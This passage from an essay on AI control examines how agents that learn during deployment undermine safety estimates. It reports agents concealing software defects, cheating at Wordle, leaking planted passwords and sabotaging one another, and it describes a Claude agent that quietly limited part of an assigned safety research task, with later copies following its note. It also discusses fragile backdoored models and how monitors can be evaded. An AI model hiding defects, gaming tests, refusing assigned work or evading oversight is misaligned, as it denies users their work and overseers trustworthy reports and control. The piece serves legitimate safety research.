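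In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem using emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had agents answer the 1,867 messages in one employee's mailbox, which covered the months before the collapse. The total number of unsafe replies rose for an agent with memory, but it also rose for an agent without memory, partly because the messages became more sensitive.

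Their solution, the trigger-probe method, keeps the test questions the same while the memory grows:

1. Start with an empty memory and let the agent process the first 200 messages, then the first 400, and so on.
2. At each point, save a read-only copy of the memory.
3. Ask the same 40 questions with each saved copy, without letting the agent remember them.
4. Ask the same questions with no memory, for comparison.

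A reply counts as a failure caused by memory only if it is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might answer a diabetic patient with details from another diabetic patient's record.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the artificial streams, designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30% to 50% as memory accumulated, while a design that kept only recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%. Failure rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose. When they shuffled the messages before the agent saw them, most of the upward trend remained, so the amount of stored material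 seems to matter more than its order.

These percentages overestimate everyday risk, partly because the researchers included questions that had already caused failures in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The model that judged the replies was also too strict. In a sample checked by a human, it attributed 161 failures to memory, and the human agreed with only 81 of those judgments.

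Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes can't explain the trend, because the mistakes don't depend on how much the agent has stored. This is doubtful for one kind of mistake. The judge sometimes counted it as a leak when the agent gave people their own data, and an agent with a longer history has more of that data to give. These mistakes made up 16% of the disagreements, so they probably don't account for the whole increase, but they could exaggerate it.

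A second experiment did not use the judge. The researchers planted unique passwords in the files of tool-using agents, then searched everything the agents wrote for those passwords. Each of 20 tasks led the agent to a note it had written earlier, which described a workflow that would expose a password. The researchers kept the note the same and varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material in memory, from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Password leaks increased in all seven combinations of model and software platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other, so the software around a model also affects how often it leaks passwords.

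That result suggests that deleting the entry responsible for a harmful lesson may not fully undo it. Deleting the workflow note would have stopped these leaks, but it would have left the ordinary developer chat that made the agent more likely to follow the note, and nobody would think to delete that chat.

More memory can improve or worsen an agent's performance. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's repeatedly summarised memory first helped it, then made it perform worse than it did with no memory. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents with memory gradually overtook those without it as they completed more tasks. An ability test from the first week could therefore overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do in the tenth.

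### Why tests before an update cannot settle behaviour after it

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even thorough black-box testing at release can't guarantee that a model will stay safe after its weights are updated. In black-box testing, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

Their definitions are simple. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be a set of forbidden pairs of questions and answers. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is aligned in the static sense if it never gives a forbidden answer, so that $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair $(x,y)$ in $\mathcal{O}$. Now train it for one step on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$:

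$$\theta^+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error on the data and $\alpha$ is the step size. The model is robust to $\mathcal{V}$ if it still gives no forbidden answers afterwards, whatever the step size. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, static alignment doesn't imply robustness for any choice of $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$. It also states that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

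This is possible because two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Model A's weights are both 1, and model B's are 10 and 0.1. Both models return any number unchanged, so no input can distinguish them.

Each model then takes one training step on a single example, in which an input of 1 should produce 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.01. The change to each weight is proportional to the other weight. Model A's weights both become 1.01, so it now multiplies its input by about 1.02. In model B, the weight of 10 causes the small weight to rise from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model now doubles its input.

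In a real network the weights form matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Bakman and colleagues replace them with $A^{-1}W_1$ and $W_2A$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Because $A$ and $A^{-1}$ cancel out, every answer stays the same. They don't cancel out in training. After one step, the answer to a chosen question $x_0$ is

$$f^+(x_0) = f(x_0) - \alpha(\bar{x}^\top x_0)W_2SW_2^\top - \alpha\,\bar{x}^\top W_1^\top S^{-1}W_1x_0 + c.$$

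Here $S = AA^\top$, $\bar{x}$ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by the model's errors on them, and $c$ doesn't depend on $S$. Before the update, $S$ has no effect on anything a tester can see, but someone can choose $S$ so that the model gives a forbidden answer to $x_0$ after the update. A wider network leaves more freedom in choosing $A$, so the number of forbidden answers they can hide this way can grow in proportion to the width.

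The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not how likely a normally trained model is to be one. To see whether the problem could occur in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well at first and badly after one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They then tried updates on other harmless data. The table shows how often the models responded safely to the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set.

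| Model | Before any update | After the original Alpaca examples | After other Alpaca examples | After Dolly (general instructions) | After GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

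Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The method also worked for other kinds of behaviour. After one update, a fragile Llama began to answer trivia questions dishonestly, which cut its accuracy from 55% to 6%. Another fragile Llama recovered all the private information it had appeared to forget.

However, the trigger was fairly specific. Maths data mostly failed to set it off, and the researchers couldn't build a working fragile model for a very small step size. Planting such a weakness would require access to training and some idea of what later updates would look like. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile.

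They report that larger models can hide more bad behaviour, but their evidence for this is limited. They attached small trainable modules, called adapters, to the same 3B Llama rather than comparing models of different sizes. They varied the adapters' rank, which sets how many weights they contain, from 2 to 16. Raising the rank increased, roughly in proportion, the number of random sequences that the model could hide until an update. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that a frontier model hides more than a small one.

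The theorem means that a control argument can't treat a model's good answers at release as a guarantee for every later version. Tests of an updated model, such as those Cursor runs on each checkpoint, are still evidence about that version, but they don't guarantee anything about the next one.

### What ordinary updates do

Updates not designed to cause trouble often do little damage. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on maths or programming. Before and after training, they scored the models on 15 measures, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction, for a total of 60 comparisons.

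After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, 47 of the 60 results were statistically equivalent to the originals, three had shifted, and ten were unclear. This is the closest to a null result for learning through weights. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shifted 18 of the 60, with about as many improvements as declines.

"Equivalent" here means within five percentage points. That margin is sensible for most behaviour but wide for sabotage, because a model that went from one harmful act in 1,000 tasks to one in 50 would still count as unchanged. The type of reward also matters. A program can check whether a maths answer is right, whereas Cursor has to infer success from how users react, and Composer found ways to exploit that.

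Shao and colleagues got less reassuring results with models trained on data they had generated themselves. Every such model they tested became less safe, and in the two they followed over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Some of the models Shao and colleagues tested started as base models, which have had no training to refuse harmful requests, while Elcock and colleagues used models that already had safety training. This may explain part of the difference.

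Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on harmless data could substantially weaken a model's refusals, but only when two conditions were both met. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a more typical case. Four models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples stayed below a 6% rate of broad misbehaviour throughout, while training on risky financial advice raised the rate.

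Detecting a harmful change inside the model before it affected behaviour would help developers. Elcock and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning kept moving a model's internal representations away from the original even when its behaviour partly recovered, so a normal test score doesn't mean the model has returned to its earlier state. But internal movement is common in harmless training too. In the Alpaca experiment, an alarm based only on the size of one such movement wrongly flagged about 69% of the saved versions.

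### Learning about the overseers

None of these studies measured whether a model deliberately learns about the people and programs that oversee it. The agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments carried over habits that had been appropriate elsewhere. They had no record of which defects auditors found and no reason to use such a record.

An experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer, because the models could discover a weakness for themselves. They played ten games of the word puzzle *Wordle* in a row, with a memory of earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of the five models cheated. They often needed several games to discover how, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The other two, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this version of the game.

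A reviewer's habits would be harder to learn than this trick, because the hidden solution worked every time and the model saw the result immediately. An agent at work might wait days for an audit result, or never learn whether anyone had looked. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also caution in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that research hasn't established how common memory failures are in deployed systems. Researchers could test directly whether an agent learns a reviewer's habits by giving two copies of it the same work history, including past audit results in only one copy's memory, and comparing how often auditors catch each copy.

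## What happens to the safety estimate when episodes are not independent

If auditors caught one of those two copies less often than the other, the chance of missing an attack would depend on what the agent had already experienced. The standard formula for a safety estimate does not account for that experience. Parts of the formula still work when the chance of a miss varies, but others can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

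### The standard formula, step by step

Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts to do something harmful, and the safeguards miss each one with probability $p$. The usual estimate goes like this:

1. The safeguards stop any given attempt with probability $1-p$. This requires $p$ to be the same for every attempt.
2. They stop all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. This requires the attempts to be independent.
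3. At least one attempt gets through with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This step needs no assumption, since the safeguards either stop every attempt or they don't.

The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that something else has happened. Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If the attempts aren't independent, it is still possible to multiply, but each factor has to be a conditional probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of missing attempt $i$ given that the safeguards stopped all the earlier ones. Then

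$$P(\text{at least one miss}) = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

This is true of any agent, whether or not it learns. The standard formula is the special case in which every $p_i$ equals $p$.

The rule of three runs the standard formula backwards, from a clean test record to a limit on $p$. A model with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

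$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the coding agent's 300 clean test tasks, this rule gives the 95% upper bound of about 1% used earlier. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 60 operations can't rule out a death rate of 5%.

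The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the rate $p$ is the same throughout. Independence allows the probabilities of the trials to be multiplied together, and a constant rate means there is a single $p$ to bound. If an agent did 30 of the 300 tasks in one session with a shared memory, those 30 may be closer to one trial than to thirty.

Reliability engineers often make the same assumptions about ordinary software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) gives a typical justification, that demands on the software are rare and that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. The second condition fails for an agent that keeps notes from one episode to the next.

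The related paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that some doubt about independence is often warranted. Both papers use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend and then work out the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. This lets assessors use correlated tests without assuming they are independent. But assessors still have to specify how much they doubt independence, and there is little data to base this on for agents that learn.

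### When the miss rate drifts

If an agent makes five attempts and the safeguards miss each with probability 1%, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. Now suppose the agent learns something from each attempt and the miss rate doubles every time, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance becomes

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.92 \times 0.84 = 28\%.$$

A test before the first attempt would have measured the 1% correctly. The error comes from using that figure for the other four.

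Some measured changes are larger than repeated doubling. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 5 hid 3% of software defects at first and 82% after ten routine repairs. The miss rate can also fall, because auditors learn too. If it halved after each attempt, the total would be about 1.9%, and the standard formula would be too pessimistic.

Drift also affects the rule of three. Suppose an agent passes 300 tests but changes after the first 250. Only the last 50 tests directly measure the current agent, and they give an upper bound of 6% on its failure rate instead of 1%. An agent that was safe for the first 250 tests and then failed 5% of the time would still pass all 300 about 8% of the time.

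Bounding the failure rate of each checkpoint separately takes many tests when the model's weights change often. With up to 33 new checkpoints a week, as at Cursor, a 1% bound for each one would take about 9,900 clean tests a week. That is feasible with automated tests, but not with a team of people that can audit 20 tasks a month.

### When one cause produces several misses

Suppose harm can occur only if a monitor, an audit and a network filter all miss the same attack, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.1% of attacks. But if the same blind spot causes every miss, all three miss the same 10%. Testing the safeguards one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each safeguard misses 10% either way.

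Even safeguards that share no parts can all miss the same attack more often than the standard estimate suggests, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 2% of easy attacks and 18% of hard ones, half of the test attacks are of each type, and the safeguards' misses are independent for any given attack. Each safeguard misses 10% of attacks on average, so multiplying the three averages gives a 0.1% chance that all three miss an attack. The actual chance is 0.29%, almost three times as high. An agent that has learned which attacks are hard, and uses only those, gets past all three 0.58% of the time.

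The same applies to repeated attempts against one safeguard, for which Anthropic's safety case also multiplies probabilities. The table shows how these calculations change if a single hidden fact, such as whether a certain trick works on the monitor, decides the outcome of every attempt.

| Event | Independent attempts | One cause decides them all |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, each missing 10%, all miss | 0.1% | 10% |
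| Five hidden side tasks in a row succeed, at 18% each | 0.02% | 18% |
| All 50 steps of a plan go unseen, at 90% each | 0.5% | 90% |
| At least one of ten attacks succeeds, at 14.5% each | 79% | 14.5% |

In the last row, the shared cause makes the estimate better. The expected number of successful attacks is 1.45 in both columns, but in the right-hand column either all of them happen or none do. Whether dependence is dangerous therefore depends on whether the harm requires one miss or many. Dependence weakens arguments that rely on a long series of lucky escapes being improbable, and any attempt to pool weak warning signs as though each were separate evidence.

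Learning can itself be the shared cause. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the model they release. After the model learns, a monitor that reads its reasoning may raise false alarms about things the model now does properly, and miss new faults that develop as its reasoning changes. If a company calibrated three monitors on the same version of the model, all three could go out of date together.

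### Evidence that safeguards fail together

Nuclear engineers have for decades collected data on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two or more components within a short time. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants generally find these failures contribute significantly to the loss of safety systems.

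The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarises its records as alpha factors. An alpha factor is the share of failure events in a group of similar components that involve a given number of them at once. In data from 1997 to 2015, about 2% of failure events in groups of two disabled both components, and about 0.5% of those in groups of three disabled all three. These shares are roughly half those in data from 1991 to 2005.

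Even small alpha factors dominate the result. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts (an invented rate). If failures were independent, two pumps would both fail once in a million attempts, and three would all fail once in a billion. With the measured alpha factors, two pumps both fail about 40 times in a million attempts, and three all fail about 14 times in a million. Adding the third pump therefore makes total failure about three times rarer, rather than the thousand times rarer that independence would imply.

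Some causes of failure spread between components more than others. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that alpha factors are two to three times the general figure for environmental causes, such as debris or abnormal temperatures, and about half the general figure for causes inside a single component, such as wear. For AI monitors, the closest equivalent to a shared environment is probably the material they all read. Three monitors that rely on the same incomplete log will all miss the actions it omits, however different the monitors are. Ma and colleagues recommend that engineers model this sort of dependence explicitly when one digital system affects several others, instead of covering it with a general correction.

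A simpler correction is the beta factor, which Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University, describes as the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components. If that share were 10% for the three safeguards above, about 1.1% of attacks would get past all three, roughly ten times the figure for independent failures.

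AI companies can't use the nuclear figures, though, because no comparable record exists for AI safeguards. Even the nuclear record is gaining fewer events, with about 33 common-cause failures a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. An untrusted model that learns during deployment might also learn which safeguards are weak, which a pump in a nuclear plant can't do.

Software is a closer analogy to AI monitors. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system follows the majority or raises an alarm if the versions disagree. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

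Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

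If the programs failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. For example, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

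The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had followed no set development method, that the acceptance tests were too short and that the problem was too small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages. They removed 82 faults before accepting those programs and found only one identical pair among them.

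In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics hadn't published the figures needed to check for that. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics' own. One of the critics took part, and failures weren't independent in that experiment either. This mostly answers the objection about method, although a stricter process might still weaken the dependence.

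Redundancy greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. With independent failures, the vote would have failed on about one.

Testing for very rare failures directly is impractical. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 300,000 years. Multiplying the failure rates of several mediocre components can give a very low estimate without that much testing, but it assumes that the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence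 at such low rates either, and that the arguments for taking it for granted are too weak.

AI-written programs also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometric mistake, regardless of language or company. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

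Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful, because majority votes of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting an unusual mistake in one program, which failed 10,469 times, and voting did little about the common mistake. Without that program, the average single program failed only about 173 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. Most of the models were small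 or old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may differ for newer ones.

These experiments concern accidental errors in programs, not attacks missed by monitors. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches is plausibly in the same position as those same-model programs. An attacker would also look for weaknesses that safeguards share, whereas random test inputs hit them only by chance. Figures from random inputs therefore probably understate how often several AI safeguards would fail together against a capable attacker.

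### When tests cover the wrong states

The estimate can be wrong even if every safeguard's miss rate stays the same and no two safeguards share a weakness. Tests measure an average over the states the agent was in during testing, but the agent may spend its time in different states during deployment.

Suppose the safeguards miss 1% of attacks when the agent has no notes about audits and 20% when it has a note about what auditors tend to check. If 2% of the test runs include such a note, the measured miss rate is about 1.4%. Six months later, half of the agent's sessions load the note, and the miss rate is 10.5%. If the agent attacks only in sessions with the note, the safeguards miss 20% of its attacks. If every test starts with an empty memory, the measured miss rate is only 1%.

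More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a learning system to a physical one that can settle into different stable patterns depending on where it starts. An agent's old notes influence which notes it retrieves and writes next, so a habit can reinforce itself. If every test run starts in similar conditions, all of them may settle into the same harmless pattern, while an unusual sequence of tasks could lead to a harmful one. So no number of good runs proves that the system has no harmful patterns. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether today's systems behave this way, and that developers may be able to design systems that avoid the problem.

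A red team knows which of its transcripts contain attacks, but in deployment, an attack that nobody notices looks exactly like a clean task. If fewer attacks are discovered over time, the agent may have stopped attacking or become better at hiding them.

### A bound that holds after any history

The standard formula can be rescued by a stronger premise. Suppose someone could show that the safeguards miss an attempt with probability at most $p$ after every possible history, including the one most favourable to the agent. Every $p_i$ in the general formula is then at most $p$, so

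$$P(\text{at least one miss}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

The familiar formula still gives an upper limit, even if the episodes are not independent and the miss rate varies. A simpler upper limit, $np$, is called the union bound. It adds the probabilities of the individual misses, so it may count some outcomes more than once but omits none.

In the drift example, the worst miss rate was 16%. For five attempts, the formula gives a limit of 58% and the union bound gives 80%, while the true figure was 28%. Both limits are correct but loose. Adding up the five rates gives 31%, which is much closer but requires knowing how the rate will change. The union bound becomes very demanding over many attempts, requiring $p$ to be at most 0.001% to keep the chance of any miss below 1% over 1,000 attempts.

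The same premise also justifies multiplying the safeguards' miss rates. If each safeguard misses at most 10% of attacks even when all the earlier ones have missed, then all three miss at most 0.1%. This requirement is strict because the third safeguard has to catch at least 90% of the attacks that got past the other two. If those attacks got through because of a blind spot that all three share, it catches none of them. Testers can check part of this by giving auditors only the attacks that the monitor missed, instead of a fresh sample.

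To put an upper bound on the total number of misses, mathematicians use a martingale, which is a running total whose expected next change is zero, given everything that has happened so far. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can change the stakes after every round, using any system, and the expected gain on the next round is still zero.

Suppose we keep a running total of an adaptive attacker's attempts. After each attempt, we add 1 if there was a miss, then subtract the probability of a miss given the whole history before that attempt. The total is a martingale, meaning its expected change at each attempt is zero, however much the attacker has learned, because the probability already takes the learning into account. If the probability never exceeds $p$, the expected number of misses in $n$ attempts is at most $np$, and a large number of misses is no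 more likely than in $n$ independent trials at rate $p$. For 1,000 attempts at 1%, the chance of 20 or more misses is at most about 0.3%.

An average success rate of 1% does not protect against many attempts succeeding together. If a single hidden cause decides every attempt, that average can mean a 1% chance that all 1,000 succeed.

Tests normally measure only the average miss rate across histories. If the miss rate over 100 runs with different histories is 1%, it might be 1% after every history, or zero after 99 of them and 100% after the other one. An agent that can steer its own history, for instance by choosing what to write in its notes, could bring about that history more often than it occurred in the tests. The rule of three also bounds only the average, so 300 runs without a miss are compatible with some histories always leading to a miss, as long as those histories occur in fewer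 than about 1% of runs.

A limit that holds after every history therefore has to come from how a safeguard works. Suppose software selects each task for audit with probability 2%, using fresh random numbers that the agent can neither see nor influence. Nothing the agent has learned can change that probability. If a plan takes 50 harmful tasks, the auditors will open at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. This guarantee doesn't cover whether they recognise the harm once they open the task. In the coding agent example they did so 95% of the time, but the people who wrote those attacks had no record of what had fooled the auditors before.

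## Coordination across episodes and copies

A plan that takes 50 harmful tasks requires coordination from one task to the next. A frozen model without memory has very few ways to coordinate. Learning during deployment can provide a way, and so can a company running many copies of the same model.

### How separate episodes come to act as one

Copies can coordinate most directly through a shared store, because one copy can act on what another has written. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an early example of this direct influence, in which several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can share a file of instructions and notes while working on one task.

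Shared weight updates can spread behavior between copies without any written notes. If training rewards what one copy did on Monday, every copy that runs the new weights on Tuesday is more likely to do it too. Weight updates are less precise than notes, though. Training could make a certain shortcut more common in every copy, but it would be a poor way to pass on which job the last session left unfinished.

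Identical copies can also make the same choice without relying on memory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 of which gave their branch (a separate working version of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, each agent had to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software, so those that match in all three tend to act alike even when they have very many options. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories. Private memories should therefore make copies less alike over time, while a shared memory should keep them similar.

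Agents can make the same choice without cooperating. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if nobody does. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Copies of one model sabotaged each other's work when they had incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, although with Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce. Agents that set prices in a simulated market did cooperate. After Anthropic removed their direct communication channels, they used a public listings board to keep matching prices to the penny. These agents all gained from the same outcome and could see what the others were doing.

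Coordination is harder when each copy knows something different. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts among them so that the ones all four shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A scheme that depended on combining scattered knowledge would probably have failed with most of these models, but the Mythos 5 result suggests that this limit won't last.

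In the coding agent example, shutting the agent down at the first catch kept the chance of any successful attack at 14.5%, however many attacks it had planned. That limit holds only if the attacks come one after another. If 20 copies attack at once, the company can't respond to the first catch before the other attacks happen. Even if the auditors still caught each attack at their usual rate of 85.5%, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeded would be $1 - 0.855^{20}$, or about 96%.

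### Plans and habits

An agent may carry a plan or a habit from one episode to the next. A plan divides a goal into steps and keeps track of which ones are done. For example, an agent moving a database to a new server over five sessions might note that steps one and two are complete, then do something in the third session that makes sense only because of those steps. A habit is a rule that the agent applies in each session without needing to know that it applies the rule in others, like the rule against asking for confirmation in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

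Plans are easier to disrupt than habits. An agent that loses its notes after the second session may be unable to continue its plan, and blocking one essential step can stop it. A habit can survive even if people delete most copies of the note that passes it on, because the next session can pick it up again from a single remaining copy.

Complex plans and habits also leave different evidence. Notes for a complex plan have to record an aim and the next step, so a reader has a fair chance of noticing something wrong. Anthropic's argument that people would come across dangerous information spreading in plain text is strongest for these notes. A habit may need only one unremarkable line, but it changes how often a behavior occurs across hundreds of sessions, which a company can measure. A plan might include each harmful step only once, so there would be no rate to measure.

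### The argument that values can spread

A habit can spread because it looks useful. Some researchers worry that goals and values could spread between copies too, and that the dangerous ones would spread best. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes this case, partly by drawing on an argument from the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen. It depends on four premises:

1. Some copy acquires a value it didn't have at release, for example because its work rewarded bad conduct or because it reflected on conflicting goals and settled the conflict in an unexpected way.
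2. Copies share memory or weight updates, so what one copy retains can change the others.
3. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, because future copies that share them will pursue the same ends. Most other values provide no such reason.
4. Most values of this influence-seeking kind are dangerous.

Under the third premise, a value that is rare at first might still become common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each session with an ordinary value passes it to 0.8 later sessions on average, and each session with an influence-seeking value passes it to 1.2. After 20 rounds, the ordinary value is about 1% as common as it was at the start, and the influence-seeking value is 38 times as common.

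The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from chatbots that persuaded people to help. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to call them up in new chats, share the prompts that produce them and post descriptions of them online. Language models that have tried to influence other models' training data were playing a persona that valued its own survival or replication. These cases fit the argument, but they don't show how often a working agent would acquire such a value, which the first premise depends on. A company can also change the numbers in the example by using a process that reviews all new notes and keeps only those useful for the work. A value would then have to survive that selection as well, however much its holder wants to spread it.

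According to the same essay, all of this is much less dangerous if people can read what the agent learns and if that learning can change the agent only to a limited extent. With text memory, a monitor can look for worrying changes in the agent's goals and for the same idea appearing in one copy after another. A filter can examine what the agent retained instead of predicting what it might learn from each experience.

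A disadvantage of text is that it is easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few documents, it could recreate itself elsewhere by giving them to another model, without stealing any weights. The essay still treats opaque shared memory as the greater danger. That seems right, though reading the memory probably makes it easier to catch bad values than bad habits. A note about wanting influence over future copies would alarm almost any reader, whereas the notes that led Sonnet 5 to hide software defects came from routine repairs.

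### The shared notebook

Anthropic described a real case of a decision spreading between copies in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, several Claude agents were working on a safety research project and sharing one notebook. They had to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent reasoned that this amounted to improving ways around safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote that decision in the notebook, and later agents also limited themselves to refining existing techniques.

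The automated scores researchers were following still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook and found that several agents had stopped doing part of the task.

This is good evidence that copies can converge on a decision their developers didn't want while the usual measurements show nothing wrong. It is weaker evidence that the notebook caused the convergence, because the first agent objected without reading anyone else's objection, and other copies of the same model might well have done so too. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to rerun the agents without the first agent's entry and count how many still held back.

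The case also involved no secrecy between the agents and no long-term goal. The agent acted on a scruple about the task and recorded what it was doing where people could read it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions whether anyone should want Claude to go along with such a request, and suspects a failure of process, perhaps combined with one of trust, more than a failure of alignment. thezvi thinks an agent that refuses should say so openly and needs the freedom to do so. This is a fair reading of the motive, but a control argument can't depend on the motive being good. The agent could have used the same notebook to pass on a worse decision, and nobody read the notebook for three days.

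### Pooling evidence over episodes

Overseers can connect episodes too. A monitor that judges each transcript separately misses patterns that appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question might be innocent. Anthropic points to attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work.

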